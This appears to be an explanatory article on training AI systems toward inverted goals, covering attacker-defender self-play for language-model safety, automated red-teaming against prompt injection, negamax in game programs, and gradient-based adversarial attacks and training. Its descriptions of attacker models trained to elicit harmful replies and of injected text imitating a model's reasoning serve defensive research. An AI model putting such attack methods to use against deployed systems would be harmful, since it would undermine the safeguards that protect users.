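# Training AI toward opposite goals on purpose: self-play, adversarial training and red-team attackers

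## What does it mean to train an AI system toward the opposite goal on purpose?

Training an AI system toward the opposite goal means using a training method to push down a score that it normally pushes up. In language-model safety, for example, one model, the defender, answers requests, and a separate program, the judge, labels each answer safe or harmful. The defender earns +1 for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one. A second model, the attacker, writes the requests and earns the reverse, +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. After each batch of exchanges, the same learning algorithm updates each model to increase its own reward. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair, with one language model in both roles.

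Researchers also work this way outside language models. Board-game programs learn by playing both sides, and engineers train image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. The practice bears on an older question about artificial intelligence, whether a capability can serve any goal equally well. Competence is easy to separate from purpose if a few lines of code can turn a defender into an equally strong attacker, and harder to separate if the attacker needs its own rewards, its own data or far more computing.

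### Rewards, policies and gradient steps

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and feedback. It acts in an environment, which returns a new situation and a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, distinguishes this from supervised learning, where the program is given a set of labelled examples in advance. For a board-game program, the situation is the position and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the next word, and the reward is often a judge's score for the whole reply.

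The rule by which the system picks its actions is its policy. In current systems this is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. In reinforcement learning it is the expected total reward, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define as an average over everything chance might do, with a discount on rewards that come later:

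J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. In chess, for example, the reward is 0 until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Until then, the program has to rely on the value function's estimate.

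None of this machinery depends on the goal, which enters through the reward. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the reward's design directly determines which policy the system learns. This makes inversion appealing, since the developer can multiply the reward by −1 and leave everything else unchanged.

The change reaches the network through the gradient step. A network contains a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. The gradient of the objective, ∇J, gives for each parameter how fast the objective would rise or fall if that parameter grew a little. Training then moves every parameter a short distance uphill:

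θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where α is the step size. For the inverted objective, −J, the plus becomes a minus and nothing else changes. Zhang and colleagues give the gradient in a form that makes the effect easy to follow:

∇J(θ) = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after that choice. Training therefore favours actions in proportion to the reward that follows them. Flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of Q and leaves the other factor unchanged, so a training step that would have made an action more likely makes it less likely.

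A toy model with a single parameter θ gives a numerical example. It answers safely with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and harmfully otherwise, with a reward of +1 for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one. Its expected reward is 2p − 1, and the gradient with respect to θ is 2p(1 − p). At θ = 0 the model answers safely half the time. With a step size of 0.1, one ordinary training step raises that share to about 51.2%, and one inverted step lowers it to about 48.8%. These changes are equal in size, but the two kinds of training can progress at different rates from other starting points. If the model starts at 90% safe, ordinary training slows down as p approaches 1, while inverted training speeds up until p falls to one half.

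### Opponents with opposite rewards

The attacker in the opening pair writes requests and the defender answers them, so the attacker is not just a defender trained with its score negated. The two compete over the same score, a situation that game theory has terms for.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. A win counts as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so a single number gives both results, and one player tries to raise it while the other tries to lower it.

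Minimax is a method for choosing a move in such a game, on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. Plaat works through a small tree in which the first player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies lead to these scores for the first player:

| First player's move | Scores after the three replies | Score the opponent will choose |
|---|---|---|
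| Left | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The first player takes the middle move and gets 2, even though each of the other two moves could lead to a 6. Plaat remarks that a minimax program is in a sense already playing itself, because it uses the same procedure to work out its own moves and its opponent's replies. Self-play training goes further because the network learns from the games.

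A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each gesture at random a third of the time. If one player favours rock, the other can gain by favouring paper. Zhang and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games an equilibrium policy is also robust, because it gives the best result available in the worst case. This is attractive for safety work because a defender at equilibrium does as well against its worst-case attacker as any defender could against its own.

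Training does not always converge when both players are learning. Each faces an opponent that keeps changing, while the usual proofs of convergence assume an environment that doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues note that players that learn independently, without accounting for this problem, may never converge, although the results are often acceptable in practice.

### Why researchers invert goals

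The main reason is to find failures before somebody else does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teaming, a term from military exercises, as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it among the pillars of AI risk assessment but warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. If a red team finds nothing, it may only be because the searchers were not good enough, which is a reason to build better ones.

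The second reason is to train against the failures once they have been found. Developers can do this with a fixed collection of attacks from human testers or real incidents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that such collections are small, so a model learns to resist the particular patterns in them but remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. At OpenAI, they instead trained an attacker model, rewarding it for making defender models fail while the defenders were also learning. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones, which give the defenders harder attacks to train against.

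Most of that work concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. OpenAI used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. On one difficult family of attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, the earlier GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the two models are several releases apart and differ in other ways, and because the attacks in that test came from GPT-Red. Even so, a gain this large is hard to explain by general improvement alone.

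Deliberate inversion is different from a sign error, where a programmer writes a plus instead of a minus and training drives the model toward what everyone meant to avoid. This happened at OpenAI in 2019. The arithmetic may be the same as in a planned inversion, but with a sign error nobody chose the goal, prepared for the resulting model or set limits on it. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, had their attacker pursue simulated private data, and automatic checks threw out attacks that broke the rules of the exercise.

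The other is misuse by outsiders, who prompt or retrain a finished model for their own harmful ends. Here somebody does choose the goal, but it isn't the developer, and no defender gets stronger as a result. Work meant for defence can still enable such misuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could use the attacks their method generates against less secure models, but they judge that the benefit to defence outweighs this risk.

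### Four readings of one claim

Reversing the sign of the goal reverses the gradient step, which seems to suggest that capability does not depend on the goal's sign. That claim can mean at least four things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

1. The training procedure runs equally well either way. Give the algorithm an objective or its negative, and it moves the score in the direction requested.
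2. Skill gained under one sign serves the other. A model that has learned to resist attacks would then have a head start in making them.
3. Both goals cost the same to reach, in data, computing and training time.
4. Changing the sign leaves the rest of the system's behaviour alone. A model that learns to attack on request would be as honest and helpful as before in everything else.

The claim about procedure is nearly a matter of arithmetic, at least for a single step. Each of the other claims needs its own experiment. To test whether skill carries over, a researcher has to compare a model already trained toward the original goal with one that wasn't. Comparing the resources each goal requires means deciding what counts as equal success at two different tasks. A test of the claim about wider behaviour has to measure behaviour on tasks the reward didn't cover. As a precaution, Wallace and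 colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into the attacker's training to keep it honest and good at following instructions, so their results don't show how much of those qualities it would have lost otherwise.

The orthogonality thesis is the broader claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents could pursue any kind of goal (Arbital, *Orthogonality Thesis*). It is about which designs could exist, and does not require every architecture or training method to suit every goal equally well.

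An invented case shows how the claim about procedure can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a language model has barely learned to program, so that one in a thousand of its programs passes an automatic test. With a reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, its expected reward is −0.998. If the sign is reversed, the same model starts at +0.998, close to the maximum of +1, before any training on the new reward. The algorithm runs with either sign, but learning to pass may take weeks of computing, while learning to fail takes almost none because nearly any string of characters fails the test.

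Skill does not carry over either. An expert programming model given the reversed reward can collect all of it by producing junk, which a beginner can do just as well, and practice at producing junk does not teach a model to pass tests. Reversing the reward could also affect the model's other behaviour. If the same network also translates letters, for example, junk might begin to appear in the translations because the reward does not penalise bad ones.

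A different version of the opposite goal would change part of this conclusion. If the model were rewarded for programs that pass every test a reviewer can see but fail a hidden one, it would get no reward for junk. It would need most of what a good programmer knows to break the program in just one place. Attackers in red teaming usually work under constraints like this. In the GPT-Red training, for instance, an attack that was invalid under the scenario's rules got no reward, however much damage it did.

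## When does negating a value function produce a competent opponent?

Negating a reward changes what a system learns from then on. Negating a value function, the learned estimate of future reward, is a more tempting shortcut because it requires no further learning. Chess and Go programs do this at every move when they estimate a position's value to the opponent and negate it to get its value to themselves. This works well enough for superhuman play with either colour. But it fails in a one-player problem small enough to solve by hand, and in a board game when both players start trying to lose.

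### How AlphaZero plays both sides

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single neural network, which takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move. The value, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

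Before each move, the program also looks ahead with a method named Monte Carlo tree search. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, divide it into selection, expansion and backpropagation. In selection, the program starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, at each point taking the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

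Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(s, a) is the probability the network gave it, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. A move scores well if it has turned out well, or if the network favours it and the search has rarely tried it. When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and the network estimates its value. Backpropagation then carries this value up the path and updates the averages, changing the value's sign at every level because the player to move changes. A position worth 0.4 to Black is worth −0.4 to White, who chooses whether to make the move that leads to it.

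AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move in training. The share of visits that each move received forms an improved policy, π, and the program draws its actual move from π. It plays both colours in this way until the game ends. Each position then gets a label z, the final result for the player who was to move there. If White won, the positions with White to move get +1 and those with Black to move get −1, so a single game supplies examples of winning and of losing. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

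l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those found by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none.

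### Why the minus sign is exact

Programmers call the sign-changing rule negamax. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write it as

V\*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) − γV\*(f(s, a))]

where f(s, a) is the position after move a, R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. One formula serves both players, since every value belongs to whoever is about to move.

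Suppose we have two moves, a and b, and the opponent has two replies to each. With γ = 1:

| Our move | Opponent's reply | Worth to us | Worth to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| a | second | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| b | first | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| b | second | +0.1 | −0.1 |

After move a, the opponent's best reply is the second one, worth 0.2 to the opponent. After move b, the best the opponent can get is −0.1. Negating these values gives us −0.2 for a and 0.1 for b, so we choose b.

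The minus sign is exact here, and the reason takes two steps. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' values are negatives of each other for any fixed pair of policies π₁ and π₂: V₂ = −V₁. But the players are choosing their policies, and each wants the best result against the other's best resistance. For the second player that is

V₂\* = max over π₂ of min over π₁ of V₂ = −(min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V₁) = −V₁\*

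The last equality holds because in these games it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first, so the "min of max" for the first player equals the "max of min". The negated value is therefore already the value against an opponent who plays well in its own interest. If both players earned a bonus for a long game, for example, their values would no longer sum to zero, and negating one player's value would not give the other's.

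All this applies to the true equilibrium values, which a trained network only estimates. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs by training opponents to reach positions that those programs evaluate incorrectly.

### Learning from the negamax rule alone

AlphaZero combines the sign change with a policy output and a deep search, so its results don't show how well the negamax rule works on its own. Boige and colleagues removed nearly everything except the sign change. Their program uses approximate value iteration, with a value network and no policy output. During training, it looks one move ahead and usually plays the move with the best estimated value, but sometimes plays a random one. For each position it reaches, it computes the right-hand side of the negamax formula from its current estimates and trains the network to predict the result.

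They tested it on Connect Four, 7×7 Hex, and artificial game trees whose true values are known by construction. Perfect solvers exist for the first two, so they could measure errors against the true values. On both, the simple method learned more accurate values than their own version of AlphaZero, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. In direct matches, scored from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), the simple method was slightly behind at Connect Four (−0.09) and well ahead at Hex (0.38). It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

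On Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-move lookahead lost to agents from the MiniZero project, which searched with 200 simulations. But those agents played better when Boige and colleagues replaced MiniZero's value network with their own. A network can apparently learn accurate values without search, but search still helps in choosing good moves in larger games. The method has not yet been tested on full-size Go or chess.

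Training was also stable, diverging in none of the 20 runs on Connect Four and Hex, although this combination of techniques has a reputation for instability. Boige and colleagues suggest that the minus sign may be the reason. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, but the network estimates them at +0.1 and −0.1. Taking the maximum gives +0.1, an overestimate. In a one-player problem, this overestimate passes to the previous state, where another maximum can add to it. In a two-player game, it reaches the previous position as −0.1, an underestimate for the other player, and the next maximum tends to push it back toward zero. They present this as a hypothesis, and their comparison can't confirm it because both methods use the sign change and differ in how much they search.

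### One decision-maker, two rewards

Now take away the opponent. An agent in state A can go to state B or state C, where it makes one more choice. B offers a reward of +10 or −10, and C offers +2 or −1. With no opponent, the optimal values obey the Bellman equation, the one-player counterpart of the negamax formula:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV\*(s′)]

The second term has a plus sign because the same agent chooses in the next state s′. For an agent that maximizes reward, B is worth 10 and C is worth 2, so it goes to B.

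Suppose a developer wants an agent that seeks the lowest reward, and tries to save on training by negating these values.

| State | Rewards on offer | Optimal value | Negated value | True value under the inverted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +10 or −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| C | +2 or −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The negated values are −2 for C and −10 for B, so the agent goes to C. There it takes the reward of −1, which counts as 1 under the inverted reward. It could have gained 10 by going to B and taking the reward of −10.

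The mistake arises because the original value of B assumes that the agent will take the +10 when it gets there, and negating the value keeps that assumption. The −10 is what a reward-minimiser would score if it went to B and then handed the decision to a reward-maximiser. This is the right value to use in a two-player game. If a reward-maximising opponent made the choices at B and C, the minimiser would be right to go to C, since it would lose 2 instead of 10.

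In any one-player problem, inverting the reward negates the value V^π of each fixed policy π. The best value under the inverted reward is therefore −(min over π of V^π), while the negated optimal value is −(max over π of V^π). The negated optimal value is too low by the difference between the best and worst policies' values, so it is correct only where every policy earns the same, and the error is largest where the agent's choices matter most. It is 20 too low in B and 3 too low in C. This error steered the agent away from the state where a reward-minimiser had most to gain.

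The Bellman equation works as well for −R as for R, so a developer who inverts the reward and solves the equation again will get a competent minimiser of R. The previous section's claim about the procedure therefore holds, but a value function already solved for R is not equally suited to both rewards.

### Playing to lose

The same failure can occur in board games, for example when a chess player wants to lose to an opponent who wants to win. Only one player's reward has changed sign, so both now want the same result and the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose one move leads to a dead draw, worth 0, with only the two kings left. Another leads to a strong position, worth +0.5 if the player keeps trying to win, in which the player could walk into checkmate on the next turn. Negating the values makes the draw look better, at 0 against −0.5, but a player who chooses it can never lose.

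The right recursion for this case has no sign changes, because the player to move at every level wants the same result, a win for the opponent. Losing to an opponent who is trying to win is usually easy, so a bad method may still lose, but more because of the opponent's moves than the ones it chooses.

In other games both sides try to lose. In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, and captures are compulsory. These games are zero-sum again, so negamax applies and self-play training works as before. But negating the ordinary game's value function does not work, because its values are calculated for an opponent who is trying to win the ordinary game. If the four numbers in the earlier tree are final scores, reversing them makes them worth −0.6 and +0.2 to us after a, and −0.3 and −0.1 after b. The opponent now picks whatever is worst for us under the new scores, which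 makes a worth −0.6 and b worth −0.3. The old values of the two moves were −0.2 and 0.1, and negating them gives 0.2 for a and −0.1 for b. A player who relied on these negated values would choose a, expecting 0.2, and get −0.6.

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested transfer between two games with opposite goals. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and the first to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. In Misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. They trained an AlphaZero-style network on each game for 20 hours, using an 11×11 board, then had each network play the other game against the network trained for it. Neither won any of its 300 games. The Hex network transferred much better to larger boards, winning every game on 13×13 and 19×19 boards against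 networks trained at those sizes.

These networks played the other game unchanged, without their value output negated, so the 0% doesn't measure how well negation would have worked. The tree suggests that negation would not have made them competent. The policy output is another obstacle because it favors moves that build chains, and changing a sign doesn't turn good moves for one game into good moves for the other.

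Soemers and colleagues then trained each transferred network for 20 more hours on its new game. The Hex network beat the network trained only on Misère Hex in 98.33% of games, while the Misère network won 45.33% of its games at ordinary Hex. The transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total, twice as long as their opponents, which makes the Hex network's result less impressive and the Misère network's more disappointing. Earlier training also doesn't always help, since a network that started on 19×19 Hex won only 3.33% of its games at Misère Hex after the same extra training.

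Training on 11×11 Hex did help the network play the inverted game, Misère Hex. When the researchers reset the last layers before the two outputs and then retrained, the Hex network still won 93% of its games at Misère Hex. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from earlier layers, which turn the board into useful features. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) draws the same distinction for this pair of games: the policy and value functions transfer badly, but the learned features can still be useful. This is plausible because a player has to see which chains are nearly complete, whether the aim is to finish them or to avoid finishing them.

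### Do the two players have opposite goals?

One could object that AlphaZero is not an example of inversion, because both of its players have the same goal, which is for the side to move to win. On this view, the network pursues that one goal for each player in turn, and there are no opposed values.

AlphaZero's design gives the objection a good deal of support. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain that the program turns the board around when Black is to move, so the network always sees the position from the mover's side, with pieces labelled "own" and "opposing". Another input gives the mover's colour. The network can use this because the two starting positions still differ after the turn (White's king starts to the right of the queen, Black's to the left), but it does not change what counts as success.

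The players' goals are identical if we describe them relative to the player, as "I win", but opposed if we describe them as states of the world, "White wins" and "Black wins", since no result can satisfy both. Two runners in the same race also share the goal "I win", and they are still in conflict. AlphaZero shows that one set of learned skills can work for either side of a conflict, including a side whose only goal is to stop the other from getting what it wants.

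Negating a chess network's value function can produce a competent opponent because chess is nearly symmetrical. Both players have the same kinds of pieces, the same moves and the same winning condition, so turning the board around converts "stop White from winning" into a problem the network has already practised. The attacker and defender in language-model training have no such symmetry, so relabelling them doesn't turn one job into the other. The chess network has also played both colours since training began, so the opposite goal is never new to it. Misère Hex is a better test of a new opposite goal because it inverts the goal "the side to move wins" itself, and the network's existing skill didn't help there until it had trained again.

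### Storing knowledge for any reward

Negating an ordinary value function fails because the function keeps only the return from the best course of action. In the A, B, C example, B's value of 10 doesn't show that a return of −10 is also available from B. Some methods avoid this problem by storing more than the best return.

One of them keeps a separate value for each goal. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with such a table can obtain the optimal values for a negated task with no further learning, under certain assumptions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, explain how it works. The agent moves through an environment with several possible end points, or goals, and a task consists of a list of the goals that pay the high reward;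 the others pay the low one. For every state s, action a and goal g, the agent stores the value of heading for g in particular, with a large penalty for ending up at any other goal. The rule for "not M", the task that wants exactly the goals M doesn't want, is then

Q(not M) = Q(all) + Q(none) − Q(M)

where "all" is the task in which every goal pays the high reward and "none" the task in which every goal pays the low one. In their experiments a wanted goal pays 2, an unwanted one −0.1, and each step on the way costs 0.1. Take a goal at the end of five such steps. Its value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if the task wants it and −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 if not. For a task that wants it, the rule gives 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is correct for the negated task.

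This rule swaps the wanted and unwanted goals but keeps the penalty for each step, which is usually what a developer who asks for the opposite task wants. If the entire reward were multiplied by −1, each step would earn 0.1, and with no discounting the agent could keep increasing its total reward by never reaching a goal.

The proof requires that each action always has the same result. Suppose there are three goals and the task is "not g₃", so g₁ and g₂ are equally good. One action leads straight to g₁ or g₂ with equal chances, and another takes a long detour that always ends at g₁. The first is better, but its value in the table is low for both g₁ and g₂, because half the time the agent ends up at the other goal and receives the penalty. An agent choosing from these goal-by-goal values may therefore take the detour. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that when outcomes are random, every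 possible set of wanted goals can require a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets. When they made movements go astray more and more often in a simulated building of 16 rooms, the stored values gave nearly optimal behaviour at first, but it then moved further from optimal. Performance fell faster with the original method than with their own version, which looks up the right values instead of calculating them. They suspect that negation is partly responsible, because it adds and subtracts three learned functions, each with its own errors.

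Successor features are more general. They describe what will happen under a policy, without the reward. The developer picks features φ(s) that describe each state, and the agent learns ψ, their expected discounted total under a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, then the policy's value is ψ·w. Negating the reward negates the weights w, so the agent can compute how well the *old* policy does under the new reward without any new learning.

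The agent still needs a new policy. In the A, B, C example, let the four features record which of the four rewards the agent collects, so that w = (10, −10, 2, −1). Under the original policy, going to B leads to the first reward and going to C leads to the third. With the weights negated, these are worth −10 and −2, so the agent makes the same mistake as before. The remedy is to train a family of policies, one for each task vector z, with features ψ(s, a, z) that also depend on z. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the formulas. The policy for z picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. For the inverted reward, the agent uses −z and the features ψ(s, a, −z). These features assume that the agent will take the −10 at B and the −1 at C, which are now worth 10 and 1, so it goes to B. The guarantee of optimality covers every reward that is a weighted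 sum of the features, so if it covers r it also covers −r.

Forward-backward representations don't need hand-picked features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks on experience without rewards. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and the backward network B takes a state that the agent might visit later. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the policy for z will visit s′ after taking action a in s, with later visits counting for less. Given a reward function r, the agent computes the task vector as an average over states, z = E[r(s)B(s)], using the formula in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

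Since z is an average of the reward times something fixed, negating the reward turns z into −z, and the agent has a policy for the opposite goal at once. The user only has to change the sign of z, which describes the task, but the network must already have learned the different set of predictions it returns for −z. Choosing the action with the lowest old score, F(s, a, z)·z, would repeat the mistake from the one-player example.

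Touati and Ollivier prove that the resulting policies are optimal for any reward if training is perfect, but in practice it isn't. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) developed a variant that converges to the intended representation with errors 100,000 times smaller than the original's and performs 24% better on average on new rewards, so the original's training must have been well short of perfect. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) adds that a developer who knows which rewards are likely should choose features for those, and that forward-backward features aren't necessarily the best ones for them. Such tuning could easily favour one sign of z, because the likely rewards for a walking robot include moving forward and seldom include falling over. Training data can be lopsided in the same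 way. Even though negating z is exact, the robot's predictions for −z will be poor if it has hardly ever fallen in its training data.

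## How does adversarial training use a model's own gradient against it?

The opponent in adversarial training can be much simpler than a player choosing moves in a board game. To make an image classifier fail, a program computes how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Adversarial training keeps producing these images as the classifier learns and teaches it to label them correctly.

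### One loss, two directions

Classifiers learn by reducing a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y for the input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside this objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of permitted changes. For images, S usually limits the change in each pixel value to a small amount ε, so that the picture looks the same to a person. The inner "max" step searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer "min" step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input.

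Both steps use the same loss and the same routine for computing gradients. That routine works backwards from the loss to everything that contributed to it, which includes the pixels as well as the parameters. The simplest version of the two steps is

attack: x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

training: θ ← θ − α∇_θL

The fast gradient sign method is an attack that keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full ε.

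The two lines have opposite signs, but they also change different variables, which matters just as much. Reversing only the sign of the training step would produce a bad classifier, not an attack on a good one.

### A worked example

For example, a classifier might have two weights, w = (2, −1), and answer "positive" when w·x is above zero. For the input x = (0.3, 0.2), whose correct label is positive, the margin m is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the classifier answers correctly. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is 0.51.

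Both gradients contain the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.40 here:

∇ₓL = −0.40 · w = (−0.80, 0.40)

∇_wL = −0.40 · x = (−0.12, −0.08)

With ε = 0.2, the attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives (0.1, 0.4). The margin is now 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs "negative" and the loss rises to 0.80.

Moving a coordinate by ε against the classifier lowers the margin by ε times the absolute value of that coordinate's weight. The total fall is therefore ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the largest possible within the limit. Images are so vulnerable because this sum has a term for every number in the image. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each had a weight of only 0.01, shifting every number by 8/255 of its range would lower the margin by about 0.96.

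The outer step now trains on the attacked input. With a step size of 1, the weights become about (2.05, −0.78). A new attack of the same size lowers the original input's margin to −0.11, compared with −0.2 before. After an ordinary training step on the unaltered input, an attack of that size would have lowered it to −0.16. The adversarial step does better because it reduces the sum of the absolute weights to 2.84, which limits how far the attack can lower the margin, while the ordinary step increases the sum to 3.04.

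### Stronger attacks

A deep network is nonlinear, so one large step can miss the most damaging change. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each network update therefore took eight gradient computations instead of one.

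An attack that takes several gradient steps might still stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. To check, researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient methods would rarely find an input with a much higher loss, though one could still exist.

The outer step also needs a justification, since the worst input changes whenever the parameters do. By Danskin's theorem, under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at the worst input, so training can treat the attacked image as a normal example. These networks don't strictly meet the conditions because they aren't smooth, and the attack only approximates the worst input. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice.

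The resulting network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training.

If the inner step is weak, the network can learn to resist that one attack and no others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a network trained on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack, with a limit of 8/255. It labelled 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

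Training against a strong attack can fail in a different way if the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that after such training their smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well from unaltered images. Such a classifier is useless, even though no attack can change its answer.

### Where the attack gets its strength

Attacks computed from other networks' gradients show how much depends on the model's own. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack on their CIFAR-10 network with gradients from three sources:

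| Source of the gradient | Accuracy of the attacked network |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Without any attack, the accuracy was 87.3%, so the last source did almost no harm.

A short loop of arithmetic, with no training of its own, can make an extensively trained network fail, because the network's own gradient shows which changes to its input will increase its error. This is good evidence for the first of the four readings, that the procedure runs equally well in either direction.

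Gradient-based adversarial training is poor evidence about agents with opposed goals. The change δ is a list of numbers that the program computes for one image and then discards. It has no policy and accumulates no skill, so it has nothing to carry over to another task and no wider behaviour to alter.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Image classifiers have become much more robust since 2017, but the problem remains unsolved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The highest AutoAttack scores in that comparison were:

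| Benchmark | Limit on each pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figure understates the progress since 2017, when the figure was 45.8%, because AutoAttack is harder to resist than the older test. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

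Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The gap averaged 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet in a comparison whose newest model dates from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports better accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, across all three benchmarks, from using the internal features of image-generating models during adversarial training.

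### Attacking a language model's activations

Pixels can change by a small amount, but words can't. An attack on a language model's text has to search through discrete substitutions, which is slow. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by changing the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as a single formula:

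min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

The early layers, f, turn a harmful request x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn these into a reply. Here y is a harmless reply, such as a refusal, and ỹ is a harmful one. The loss for a reply is low when the model gives that reply a high probability. The inner step searches for a small change δ that makes the refusal unlikely and the harmful reply likely. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite this change. As with images, the two steps push the same quantity in opposite directions.

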